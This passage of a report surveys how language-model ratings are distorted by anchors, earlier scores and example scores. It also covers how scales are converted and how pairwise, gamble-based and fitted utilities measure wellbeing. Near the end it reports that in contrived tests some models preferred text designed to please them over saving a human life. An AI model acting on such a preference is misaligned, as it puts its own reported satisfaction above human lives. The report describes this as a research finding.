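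### Irrelevant numbers

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, repeated the wheel experiment with six small open models and added similar questions, such as one about the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations. He calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and took the weighted average, instead of collecting printed answers. The table shows how far that average rose on five of the new questions when the wheel stopped at 65 instead of 10.

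| Model | Smallest change, percentage points | Largest change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | -5.9 | 46.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 13.7 | 33.7 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 13.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-2 | 5.1 | 13.4 |
| Phi-2 | 1.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.6 | 9.9 |

Across all tests, including those with other pairs of numbers, the average rose in 58 of 60 comparisons. Both exceptions came from Llama-2-7B, which seems to have mostly copied the high number. When the prompt contained a 65, its average lay between 61 and 66 on every question. The anchor changed the probabilities of many answers, not just which answer was most likely, so a probability-weighted score does not remove its influence.

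These models are too old and small to indicate how large the effect is today. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a more recent test that is closer to a rating task. A decision model named Jev read the sum of two dice, then chose a sentence for shoplifting on a scale from 3 to 9 months. Changing the sum changed the average sentence. The possible sums, 2 to 12, overlap with the numbers on the scale, as a flat number or a date could in a wellbeing prompt.

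Evidence is mixed on whether anchors influence better models less. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) first asks a model whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, is higher or lower than a given number (the anchor), then asks for an estimate. According to Jhang, the anchor influenced larger models and reasoning models less in this test. But Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed anchors more consistently than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

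The kind of anchor may explain part of the disagreement. Lou and Sun used forecasting questions, and many of their anchors were relevant, such as last week's lowest share price or a named person's prediction. Such hints can improve a forecast, so a capable model may be right to follow them.

### An earlier score for the same text

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tests how seeing a previous score for a text affects a judge's rating of it. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of moderate to good quality: five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five answers to factual questions. Eight models rated them from 0 to 5 using three prompts. The first contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a previous score, drawn at random from 0 to just under 4.

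A score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. Each model rated each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, for 192,000 attempted ratings. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | -0.71 | -22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | -0.41 | -14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | -0.27 | -4.4 |
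| Llama-3.2-3B | -0.25 | -3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | -0.23 | -8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | -0.07 | -5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | -0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in scores was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The acceptance rates of the two larger Llama models did not clearly change. Claude's drop varied so much between texts that the 95% confidence interval for its average runs from 0.25 to 1.14 points. Averaged over the models, scores fell by about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but by only 0.05 for code reviews.

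The scores mostly fell toward the prior score, since the texts usually deserved between 3 and 5 and the prior scores were all below 4. But the prior score may not have caused the drop, because the attempt number or the statement that an earlier version had failed could also have lowered the scores. A stronger test is whether a prior score of 1.0 lowers the rating more than a prior score of 3.9 does.

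The researchers ran this test with GPT-4.1 on a summary and a piece of creative writing. The summary's rating rose by 0.27 points for each point in the prior score. The fitted line gives a rating of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.2 after a 3.9, compared with 4.2 without a prior score. For the creative writing, the probability that the rating began with a 5 fell from 0.93 to almost zero, and a 4 became practically certain, whichever prior score the prompt contained. The researchers interpret this as a threshold effect, in which the presence of a prior score matters but its size hardly does. However, GPT-4.1 could give decimals, and its average rating was 4.36, so the size of the prior score could have moved the rating, for example from 4.6 to 4.2, without changing the first digit.

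A ceiling effect cannot fully explain the drop. Scores fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of model and text averaging between 3.0 and 4.5 in the first condition. Across all combinations, the size of the change was almost unrelated to the distance from the maximum once the analysis accounted for the model and the type of text.

All prior scores were below 4 because the experiment imitates a workflow in which only rejected texts come back for revision. It therefore did not test whether a high prior score would raise ratings. The prompt also presented the random scores as genuine, so a judge that relied on them had some reason to be stricter. The results show that a judge that sees a prior score does not give an independent rating, which matters if a program treats two ratings of an eviction as separate evidence.

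### Earlier scores for other qualities and cases

The scores a model has just produced can also influence its next ones. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, all in one reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, so the second score added almost no information to the first. The correlation for human experts was 0.315, partly because they gave nearly every summary a high score for consistency, which left little variation to correlate.

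A high correlation could come from one overall impression of the summary rather than from the first number. Changing the order of the qualities gives better evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rank correlation with the experts on coherence was 0.40 when it rated coherence first and about 0.36 when it rated coherence third or fourth. The drop is small, but it suggests that the earlier scores interfered with the coherence rating.

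The same risk arises when a program prompts a model to score the effects on three tenants in one reply. If the first tenant's score shifts the other two scores in the same direction, the errors add up instead of cancelling.

Earlier judgements can have this effect even without numbers. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer yes-or-no questions about computer code, online comments and meals. Each question came either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, in the direction of the majority. Five earlier answers had as much influence as fifty, and the effect was about twice as large on questions where the model was already uncertain. Some of the influence of earlier scores may therefore come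 from a run of favourable or unfavourable verdicts rather than from the numerals.

### Example scores and changes to the rubric

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began the work in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after a problem with a financial advice assistant. Adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt had shifted the scores of unrelated answers. The researchers had five models score chatbot responses from 1 to 5, with a description of each score. The ordinary prompt listed the descriptions from 1 to 5 and contained no example. The table shows how often three of the models changed their score after one change to the prompt, on the largest set of responses (2,780).

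| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 24.2% | 46.2% |
| Descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 30.9% | 34.9% |
| Letter grades instead of numbers | 18.2% | 19.9% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer with a score of 5 | 45.5% | 39.0% | 36.5% |

The reference answer changed the most scores in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset. The experiments with reversed scales showed that some scores change even between identical runs, so these percentages overstate the effect of the prompt.

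When the prompt included a reference answer with a score of 5, the models' scores agreed with human ratings about as well as under any other condition, and usually better than without a reference. The reference gives the model a good answer to compare with, so much of the change in scores may be a correction. Li and colleagues did not test the same reference without a score, so their results can't separate the effect of the text from that of the number.

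The results for references worth 1 to 4 are harder to justify. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write an answer to match each description, then check each other's work. DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models tended to give the responses scores close to the reference's score. The responses were the same each time, so they cannot have deserved different scores beside different references. A shift toward 5 might have been harder to see, because some models already gave many 5s. Without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses.

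### The same injury after a 2 and after an 8

Suppose a program rates harm from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme), and a tenant breaks her wrist on a loose stair. One prompt includes an example scored 2, and another includes an example scored 8. Whether the injury should get the same score with both prompts depends on what the examples describe.

| Number in the prompt | What a sound rater would do |
|---|---|
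| A flat number, 2 or 8 | Give the wrist the same score |
| A minor harm scored 2, or a grave harm scored 8 | Give about the same score, if both examples fit the scale |
| A week without hot water, scored 2 or 8 | Score the wrist higher after the 8 |

In the last row, the example changes the meaning of the scale. If a week without hot water is an 8, a broken wrist must be about a 9. A model that rates the wrist 4 when the hot water is a 2, and 7 when the hot water is an 8, has moved in the right direction, but its second rating is wrong because it places the wrist below the hot water.

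For the other two rows, a simple model of the error is

score = (1 - k)x + ka

where x is the score without an anchor, a is the anchor and k is the strength of the pull. If the wrist deserves a 5 and k is 0.25, it gets 4.25 after a 2 and 5.75 after an 8. Now suppose the landlord can either repair the stair or stop a noise that harms three tenants by 1.5 each. Preventing the injury is worth more, 5 to 4.5. If the program rates the noise without an example and the injury after a 2, the injury counts for only 4.25 and the landlord leaves the stair broken.

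The error does less damage if the same example precedes every rating. It then shifts and stretches all the scores in the same way, which preserves the order of the totals if the program rates all three tenants under both options. After an example score of 2, the scores for the injury and the two unaffected tenants total 5.25, and those for the noise total 4.88. After an 8, the totals are 9.75 and 9.38. The stair ranks higher both times. But a real anchor may not change every score by the same proportion. The prior score affected GPT-4.1's ratings of the two texts above differently.

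### Remedies

The most reliable remedy is to rate each effect in a new conversation, with no earlier scores in the prompt. Temkit recommends this for separate cases, and Stureborg and colleagues recommend it for separate qualities. *Judged in Company* (2026) tests the effect of rating many cases together, which programs do to save money. It put 2,000 cases into random batches of 25 and had five small open models judge them. For harmful comments and student answers, regrouping the cases at random changed 11% to 22% of the decisions, which is 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than harmless changes in wording did. Overall agreement with human labels hardly changed, so a test of average accuracy would have missed the problem. In four larger open models, 6% to 15% of decisions changed.

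If batches are unavoidable, a random order is better than a fixed one. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) had models score how relevant passages were to a search. In a fixed order, scores could peak at the start of every batch, and shuffling worked better. GPT-4o's batch scores stayed close to its scores for single passages, while Claude Sonnet's and Amazon Nova Pro's were mostly far lower. But shuffling does not restore the result of judging each case alone. In *Judged in Company*, even the majority verdict from fifteen random batches differed from the verdict on the case alone 8% to 18% of the time.

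The evidence for balancing the anchors is mixed. Lou and Sun gave GPT-4 a high and a low prediction together on twelve questions. It returned almost exactly to its original answer on the eight questions where the predictions lay on either side of that answer, but stayed well away from it on the four where both lay on the same side. In Temkit's experiment, an equal mix of earlier "yes" and "no" answers still moved the models toward "no". For wellbeing, a balanced set of examples would include harms and benefits at several distances from the neutral point, but these experiments did not test such a set.

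Telling the model to ignore the anchor does not reliably reduce its effect. In Lou and Sun's experiments, neither this instruction nor step-by-step reasoning made much difference. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, prior scores lowered GPT-4.1's rating of the summary by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard them and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. The warning stopped the rating from varying with the size of the prior score, so a researcher who checked only for that would have thought the warning had worked.

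The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. With the ordinary prompt, a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy after a wrong label was 74%. Developers who have to keep earlier scores in the prompt should therefore test the warning on their own ratings, by comparing them with ratings of the same cases from prompts without earlier scores.

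## Attempts to convert different scales into one measure

A program that gathers wellbeing ratings from several sources may get some on a scale from 0 to 100 and others on a scale from 1 to 7. Before adding them, it has to put them on one scale. Linear rescaling turns a score x on a scale from a to b into a score y on a scale from c to d:

y = c + (x - a)(d - c)/(b - a)

A 65 on the scale from 0 to 100 becomes 1 + 65 × 6/100 = 4.9 on the scale from 1 to 7. The formula matches the endpoints and midpoints of the two scales, so it is correct only if the model uses both scales the same way. In the experiments with different ranges, shifts remained after rescaling, especially when one scale included negative numbers.

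### Testing a conversion

To test a conversion formula, a researcher has the model rate the same cases several times on each scale and fits a straight line to the average scores. If the fitted line differs from the formula's because the model is consistently more lenient on one scale, the researcher can use the fitted line instead. The conversion is less reliable the farther individual cases lie from the fitted line.

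Random variation between runs accounts for some of that distance. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of repeated scores on the two scales, m the slope of the line, and k the number of runs on each scale. Random variation alone should then scatter the cases around the line with a standard deviation of about

√((s₂² + m²s₁²)/k)

A line with a slope of 0.06 can convert scores from a 0 to 100 scale to a 1 to 7 scale. If repeated scores vary by 6 points on the first scale and 0.5 on the second, and ten runs are averaged on each, this variation should typically put cases about 0.2 points from the line. Rounding to whole numbers can contribute about 0.3 points if the model gives the same number every time. If cases typically lie 0.5 points from the line, something besides random variation and rounding is affecting the scores.

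The researcher then checks whether the remaining errors depend on the case, for example whether evictions tend to lie above the line and repairs below it. If a model gives a rent cut and a new boiler 65 out of 100 each, but averages 4.5 for the rent cut and 5.5 for the boiler on the scale from 1 to 7, no formula can convert 65 into both numbers.

Two scales can correlate highly and still fail this test. If the correlation is r, the standard deviation of the errors around the line is √(1 - r²) times the standard deviation of the scores. With a correlation of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the scores, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.47 points. Including a few extreme cases can also raise the correlation without making the conversion more accurate for ordinary cases.

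A high correlation can hide a nonlinear relationship that changes a decision. For whole-number gains from 1 to 9, the correlation between the gains and their square roots is 0.99. Yet taking square roots reversed the choice between act A, with gains of 9 and 1, and act B, with gains of 4.5 and 4.5.

Passing the test shows only that the two scales are interchangeable. If a model scored every gain as its square root on both scales, the line would fit perfectly, but both sets of totals would be wrong.

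### Agreement across scales and between runs

*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) compared agreement between scales with agreement between repeated runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and four open 7-billion-parameter models rated 1,000 texts for each of four qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. They used scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, a verbal scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and a yes-or-no choice.

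The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Ratings on the 1–5 scale agreed better with those on the 1–10 scale than with those on the verbal scale, and the yes-or-no answers agreed poorly with the 1–10 scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest of the five models on a popular test of general chatbot ability, but the small Mistral model was usually more consistent.

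A smaller test on harmlessness shows why the comparison with repeated runs matters.

| Model and temperature | Repeated runs, 1 to 5 | Repeated runs, 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 against 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 against verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, temperature 1 | 0.683 | 0.801 | 0.678 | 0.054 |
| Llama 2, temperature 0.1 | 0.951 | 0.997 | 0.688 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, temperature 1 | 0.954 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.908 |

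At a temperature of 1, Llama's scores on the two numeric scales agreed about as well as repeated scores on the 1–5 scale, so random sampling seemed to explain the disagreement. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 removed most of the random variation but hardly changed the agreement between the scales, so most of the disagreement at that temperature must come from the change of scale. GPT-4 Turbo did much better, with almost as much agreement between the numeric scales as between runs.

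Lee and colleagues do not state how they converted the two numeric ranges to a common scale. Alpha counts a uniform shift as disagreement, so a low value could reflect an error that a fitted line would remove, or one that varies from case to case. The models are also old. A wellbeing program would need to repeat the comparison with its own model and check the errors for individual cases.

### Matching percentiles and fitting curves

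If a straight line does not fit, a researcher can convert scores by rank. Percentile matching replaces a score with the score that has the same percentile rank on the other scale. If 65 is higher than 80% of the model's scores on the 0–100 scale, and 5.5 is higher than 80% of its scores on the 1–7 scale, then 65 becomes 5.5.

This method assumes that both sets of scores come from the same cases, or from equally good ones, and that both scales rank the cases in the same order. It can correct for any nonlinear relationship between the scales, but the converted scores have the target scale's spacing, even if it is uneven.

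The researcher has to work out the conversion once, on a fixed set of cases. Recalculating the percentiles for each act would force every act's effects into the same distribution, so a mass eviction would have the same average score as a mass repair.

A second approach fits a curve to human ratings of the same cases. Isotonic regression, a common method, finds the curve that comes closest to the human ratings without going down as the model's score rises. Suppose the average human rating is 6.2 for cases the model scores 6, 8.1 for those it scores 7 and 7.9 for those it scores 8. If the groups are the same size, the method converts a 6 into 6.2 and both a 7 and an 8 into 8.0.

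The converted score estimates the average human rating of cases with the same model score, so the method does not penalise a model for justified caution. But it assumes that the points on the human rating scale are evenly spaced and that new cases resemble the ones used for fitting. The curve is least reliable where there are few human-rated cases, as is probably true for severe harms.

### Statistical models with cut points

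Another method treats scores as rough readings of a hidden quantity. Each case i has an unknown value θ(i), and cut points divide the range of possible values into sections, one for each score. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* uses a model of this kind to combine ratings from several language models. Without the term for peers' answers, which that study also examines, the probability that judge j gives case i a score above k is

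P(score above k) = σ(α(j)(θ(i) - β(j)) - κ(k))

Here β is the judge's severity, α is how strongly the judge responds to differences between cases, and κ(k) is the cut point between score k and the next score. The function σ, also used in the formula for learning utilities from pairs, turns any number into a probability.

Suppose a heating repair has a value of 2, the cut point between 7 and 8 is 1, and the cut point between 8 and 9 is 3. A judge with α = 1 and β = 0 scores the repair above 7 with probability 0.73 and above 8 with probability 0.27. A more severe judge with β = 1 scores it above 7 with probability 0.5. The model can therefore assign the repair the same value even though the two judges give it different scores.

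In this version, all judges share the same cut points, so they can differ only in severity and responsiveness. A researcher combining different scales could treat each scale as a separate judge with its own cut points, which would allow for steps of unequal width and a different bend on each scale. To estimate the cut points, the researcher would need cases rated on more than one scale, or at least a chain of shared cases that connects the scales.

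Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fit a related model to scores and pairwise comparisons together. The model allows for differences in severity, unequal steps between scores, and preferences for longer answers or answers in a particular position. On a benchmark of chatbot answers, the corrected ranking of the chatbots had a rank correlation of 0.80 with an uncorrected one, which on the measure they used means the rankings disagreed on about 10% of pairs.

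That disagreement shows that the corrections affect the ranking, but it doesn't show that the corrected ranking is right. In simulations, where the true ranking was known, the corrected model usually recovered it from fewer comparisons. Katoch and colleagues point out that researchers still have to check whether the hidden quantity is the one they want to measure.

These models also assume a particular form of random error. The formula above uses the logistic curve, which sets the unit of the hidden quantity. If a judge's errors were larger for some kinds of cases than for others, the estimated distances between cases could be wrong even if the model predicted most scores well.

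### Reference cases

Cases of known value can fix the unit and the zero of a scale, but only if the model can tell them apart.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* set the value of every correct reference answer to a benchmark question at +1.5 and of every wrong one at -1.5. Six language models served as judges, four of them on all three benchmarks. These four also rated the reference answers with and without seeing the benchmark's correct answer.

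They gave a 4 or 5 to 97.5% of the correct reference answers when they saw the correct answer, and to 73.3% when they didn't.

The average ratings of right and wrong answers were 3.30 points apart when the judges saw the correct answer and 1.59 points apart when they did not. The reference values are 3 units apart, so in a simple linear conversion one rating point would equal about 0.9 units with the correct answer shown and 1.9 units without it. The study set its scale using ratings made with the correct answer shown, but the judges rated all the other answers without it. The statistical model still passed the usual technical checks, which test whether the calculation has settled on a stable result, not whether the judges can tell good answers from bad ones.

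A wellbeing program should therefore give the model the same kind of information about the reference cases as about the other cases it rates. If the model can barely distinguish the reference cases from one another, they don't provide a useful scale.

Reference cases are also harder to find for wellbeing than for tasks where a benchmark can supply the correct answer, because nobody can look up how many units of wellbeing a tenant loses in a winter eviction. The safest reference is an action that plainly affects nobody, which gives the neutral point but not the size of a unit.

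In research on human wellbeing, the "neutral point" is the level at which a person's wellbeing is neither positive nor negative (Dupret and Plant, 2026, *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*). Researchers often equate this level with death or non-existence. It differs from the zero for effects, which is an action that changes nothing. A program that compares a repair with a repainting needs only the zero for effects. To compare a repair with saving a life, it also needs the zero for whole lives, which it cannot get from the zero for effects.

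### Pairwise comparisons

A researcher can avoid numeric scales by asking which of two effects is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns many such answers into scores. If z(i) and z(j) are the scores of two cases, the probability that a judge prefers i is

P(i over j) = exp(z(i)) / (exp(z(i)) + exp(z(j)))

Only the gap between two scores matters, and it equals the natural logarithm of the odds that the model prefers one option to the other. If a model prefers a heating repair to a new washing machine 73% of the time, the odds are 0.73 to 0.27 and the gap is about 1 unit. A preference of 88% corresponds to a gap of about 2 units, and 50% to a gap of zero.

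Bradley-Terry scores can also be used to predict choices. If the model prefers the repair to the washing machine 73% of the time, and the washing machine to fresh paint 73% of the time, it should prefer the repair to the paint about 88% of the time. If it does not, no set of Bradley-Terry scores describes its choices well.

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested pairwise comparisons against direct scores on three sets of texts: 334 survey answers about immigration, measured for fear; 935 American campaign advertisements, measured for negativity; and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, measured for grandstanding. People had already compared tens of thousands of pairs of these texts, and Bradley-Terry scores from their comparisons served as the standard.

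Five open Llama and Qwen models scored each text from 1 to 9 or compared the same pairs that people had compared. The researchers gave each model every pair in both orders and averaged its probabilities. They also calculated probability-weighted scores from the direct ratings.

The plain scores showed heaping. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8. Comparisons produced better measurements than plain scores, but probability-weighted scores ranked the texts at least as well as comparisons did. The table shows the results for the largest Qwen model, with five examples in the prompt.

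| Material | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, weighted scores | Error, comparisons | Error, weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negativity | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The error is the root mean squared difference from the standard, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. Comparisons had lower error on two of the three sets, but weighted scores ranked the effects better on all three. A program that only has to rank effects would do well with weighted scores, which also require far fewer prompts. Rating 100 effects takes 100 prompts, while comparing every pair would take 4,950. A sample of the pairs is usually enough, but even 20 comparisons per effect would take 1,000 prompts.

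The choice is less clear for a program that adds up effects, because such a program depends on the distances between scores. Comparisons seem better because their errors were smaller, but the standard also consisted of Bradley-Terry scores. Human and model comparisons therefore went through the same formula, which could make the distances look similar even if they did not match real differences in fear or grandstanding.

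The study also shows that a high correlation can hide errors in distance. On the advertisements, Llama-3.3-70B ranked the texts about as well as the largest Qwen model but made larger errors. It assigned so much probability to a single score for each text that weighting the scores by probability barely changed them. After conversion to a common range, the scores were still bunched around 0.0, 0.9 and 1.0.

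The human standard is imperfect too. Experts' direct ratings of the advertisements had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the scores from human comparisons, slightly lower than the best language model's. When four people re-examined pairs of immigration answers on which the model and the human standard strongly disagreed, they usually agreed with the model.

Licht and colleagues also trained smaller models on the human comparisons, using the same kind of loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used to learn utilities. With 2,000 training pairs, DeBERTa reached rank correlations of 0.89 on fear, 0.89 on negativity and 0.73 on grandstanding. The best results from prompting were 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66. A small model trained on pairs can therefore match a much larger one if someone first collects the human judgements.

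### Whether the gaps measure wellbeing

The gap between two Bradley-Terry scores shows how reliably a judge tells two cases apart, which can differ greatly from how much better one is than the other. This is easy to miss because the scores have decimals and definite gaps, which make them look like a cardinal measure.

A model comparing a rent cut of £101 a month with one of £100 should choose the larger cut every time, so the formula makes the gap between them infinite, although the extra pound hardly affects the tenant. The same model might choose a warmer flat over a quieter one only 60% of the time. That gives a gap of 0.4 units, even if choosing the wrong flat would matter a great deal to the tenant.

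The usual defence is that such easy pairs are rare and that, across varied cases, larger differences in wellbeing produce more consistent choices. This is plausible as a rough tendency, but equal units require the random part of the judgement to be the same size for every pair. It also cannot be established from the choices alone that this random part is measured in units of wellbeing.

The same choices also fit a different set of values. If v = exp(z), the formula becomes

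P(i over j) = v(i) / (v(i) + v(j))

The z and v values give identical probabilities, so no comparison can show which of them a program should add. Suppose one act's effects on two people have z scores of 3 and 0, while another act's effects have z scores of 2 and 2. The second act has the higher total if the program adds z values (4 to 3), but the first does if it adds v values (about 21.1 to 14.8).

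Bond and Lang's objection to happiness surveys also applies to choices. Researchers normally add z because, in the model, differences in z cause the choice probabilities, but this is an assumption about the judge. As with ratings, a comparison with an independent measure would be better evidence.

The size of the unit depends partly on the temperature at which the model chooses. When a model chooses between two answer tokens, halving the temperature doubles the log odds, so a gap of 1 unit becomes 2. If the log odds double for every pair, the scores only stretch, so the change matters mainly when a program combines scores from different models or temperatures.

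Comparisons do not provide a neutral point either, because adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps between scores and the comparison probabilities unchanged. Katoch and colleagues note that a comparison can show that one answer is better than another but not that both are bad. If a program compares only harms, the least bad one will still get the highest score, and the scores will not show that it is a harm.

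One remedy is to have the model also rate an action that changes nothing, then subtract that score from all the others. This works only if the model rates that action sensibly relative to small gains and small losses. It would be safer to include several such actions and check that their scores are about equal.

### Choices between gambles

Gambles offer a way to measure differences that does not depend on random error in choices. A researcher gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, then looks for a gamble between them that the model finds exactly as good as a third outcome. If the gamble gives the best outcome with probability p, then the utility of the third outcome is

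U = p × 1 + (1 - p) × 0 = p

Suppose the worst outcome is an eviction and the best is a renovated flat at half the rent. The model rates a repaired heating system as good for the tenant as an 80% chance of the best outcome, a new washing machine as good as a 65% chance, and no change as good as a 60% chance. Compared with no change, the repair is worth 0.20 and the washing machine 0.05, so the repair counts four times as much. The method also gives a neutral point, which is the value of "no change".

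The researcher varies the probability in the question and records which option the model chooses. The model doesn't have to state a utility as a number, so its preference for numbers such as 70 or 80 affects the result less. That preference could still have some effect, because the probability is itself a number in the prompt.

A new gamble can test the numbers. In the example, the repair lies halfway between no change and the best outcome, so the model should find it exactly as good as a gamble with an even chance of each. If the model strongly prefers either the repair or the gamble, its choices do not follow the single scale suggested by the first three answers.

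This method assumes that the judge evaluates a gamble by its average utility. A judge who dislikes risk will prefer the certain repair to a gamble with a higher average benefit, and the method will count this caution as extra value in the repair. Even consistent choices may therefore reflect both the size of a benefit and the judge's attitude to risk. Whether a measure of total welfare should include that attitude is a moral question, so it can't be answered from the choices alone.

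### Utilities fitted to a model's own preferences

Researchers have also fitted utilities to what models say they prefer for themselves. Williams (2026) describes two such projects in *Do bots feel bad?*. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between hypothetical states of the world. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026) then used the same approach to compare conversations.

In the second project, a prompt contained two conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". The researchers collected such answers about text, images or sound from 56 models. They fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each option an average utility μ and a standard deviation s. If the variations are independent and follow a bell curve, the probability of choosing i over j is

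P(i over j) = Φ((μ(i) - μ(j)) / √(s(i)² + s(j)²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. As with Bradley-Terry scores, the size of a gap depends on the assumed random variation. A gap of 1 unit predicts a preference of 76% if both standard deviations are 1, and 92% if both are 0.5.

Ren and colleagues went further than most studies in testing whether the utilities were cardinal. They had models compare bundles of several options. If the value of a bundle follows from the values of its parts, the distances between those values are meaningful, not just their order. Williams accepts that the results suggest cardinal structure in the models' preferences.

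The project also reports a zero point between good and bad experiences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* website places helping to debug code at +0.70 and a user's attempt to bypass the model's safety rules at -1.63, but it does not explain how the researchers located the zero. Researchers can in principle use bundles to locate it, because adding a neutral option to a bundle should make the bundle neither better nor worse. Setting the zero at an arbitrary average would not work, because half of a set of entirely pleasant experiences would then count as bad.

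The models also rated single conversations from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the utilities from comparisons, although agreement was better in more capable models. At a correlation of 0.47, a linear fit would account for about 22% of the variation in either measure, which is far too little to convert one into the other for individual cases.

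Williams's main objection is that consistent choices allow a researcher to describe a model as if it were maximising a utility, but do not show that any such quantity inside the model produces the choices, or that the quantity is a form of pleasure. The answers could come from learned judgements about which conversations are valuable, from beliefs about how an assistant should feel, or from playing a role.

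Ren and colleagues offer some evidence that the utilities exist beyond the models' answers. A simple predictor using the internal activity of twelve open models predicted their choices with 82.9% accuracy, close to the 84.6% achieved by utilities fitted directly to the choices. The models also tended to end low-utility conversations when they had the option, some much more than others.

Williams replies that the researchers did not alter the internal activity to see whether the choices changed. A model might also end a conversation because it has learned that the topic is inappropriate, and report sadness for the same reason. He cites later work by Gilg and colleagues that did alter such activity. The change affected one model's choices as predicted but had no effect in a larger model.

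Even if all these objections failed, the utilities would not measure human wellbeing. On the Center for AI Safety's list, conversations with a user in crisis score -1.34 and formatting data scores +0.50. These scores describe which conversations the models report preferring, not how bad the crisis is for the user or how much the conversation helps. An hour spent with someone in crisis may do far more good than an hour of formatting.

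In contrived tests, some models preferred text that researchers had designed to please them over saving a human life. A program that measured welfare by these preferences would make the same choice.

The utility function that Hendrycks and colleagues trained is of the other kind, because it estimates how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. The formulas for fitting utilities are the same for both kinds, so researchers can't tell from the numbers alone which one they have measured and have to look at the question they asked. A program that adds up tenants' welfare should ask a model which outcome is better for the tenant, not which outcome the model prefers.
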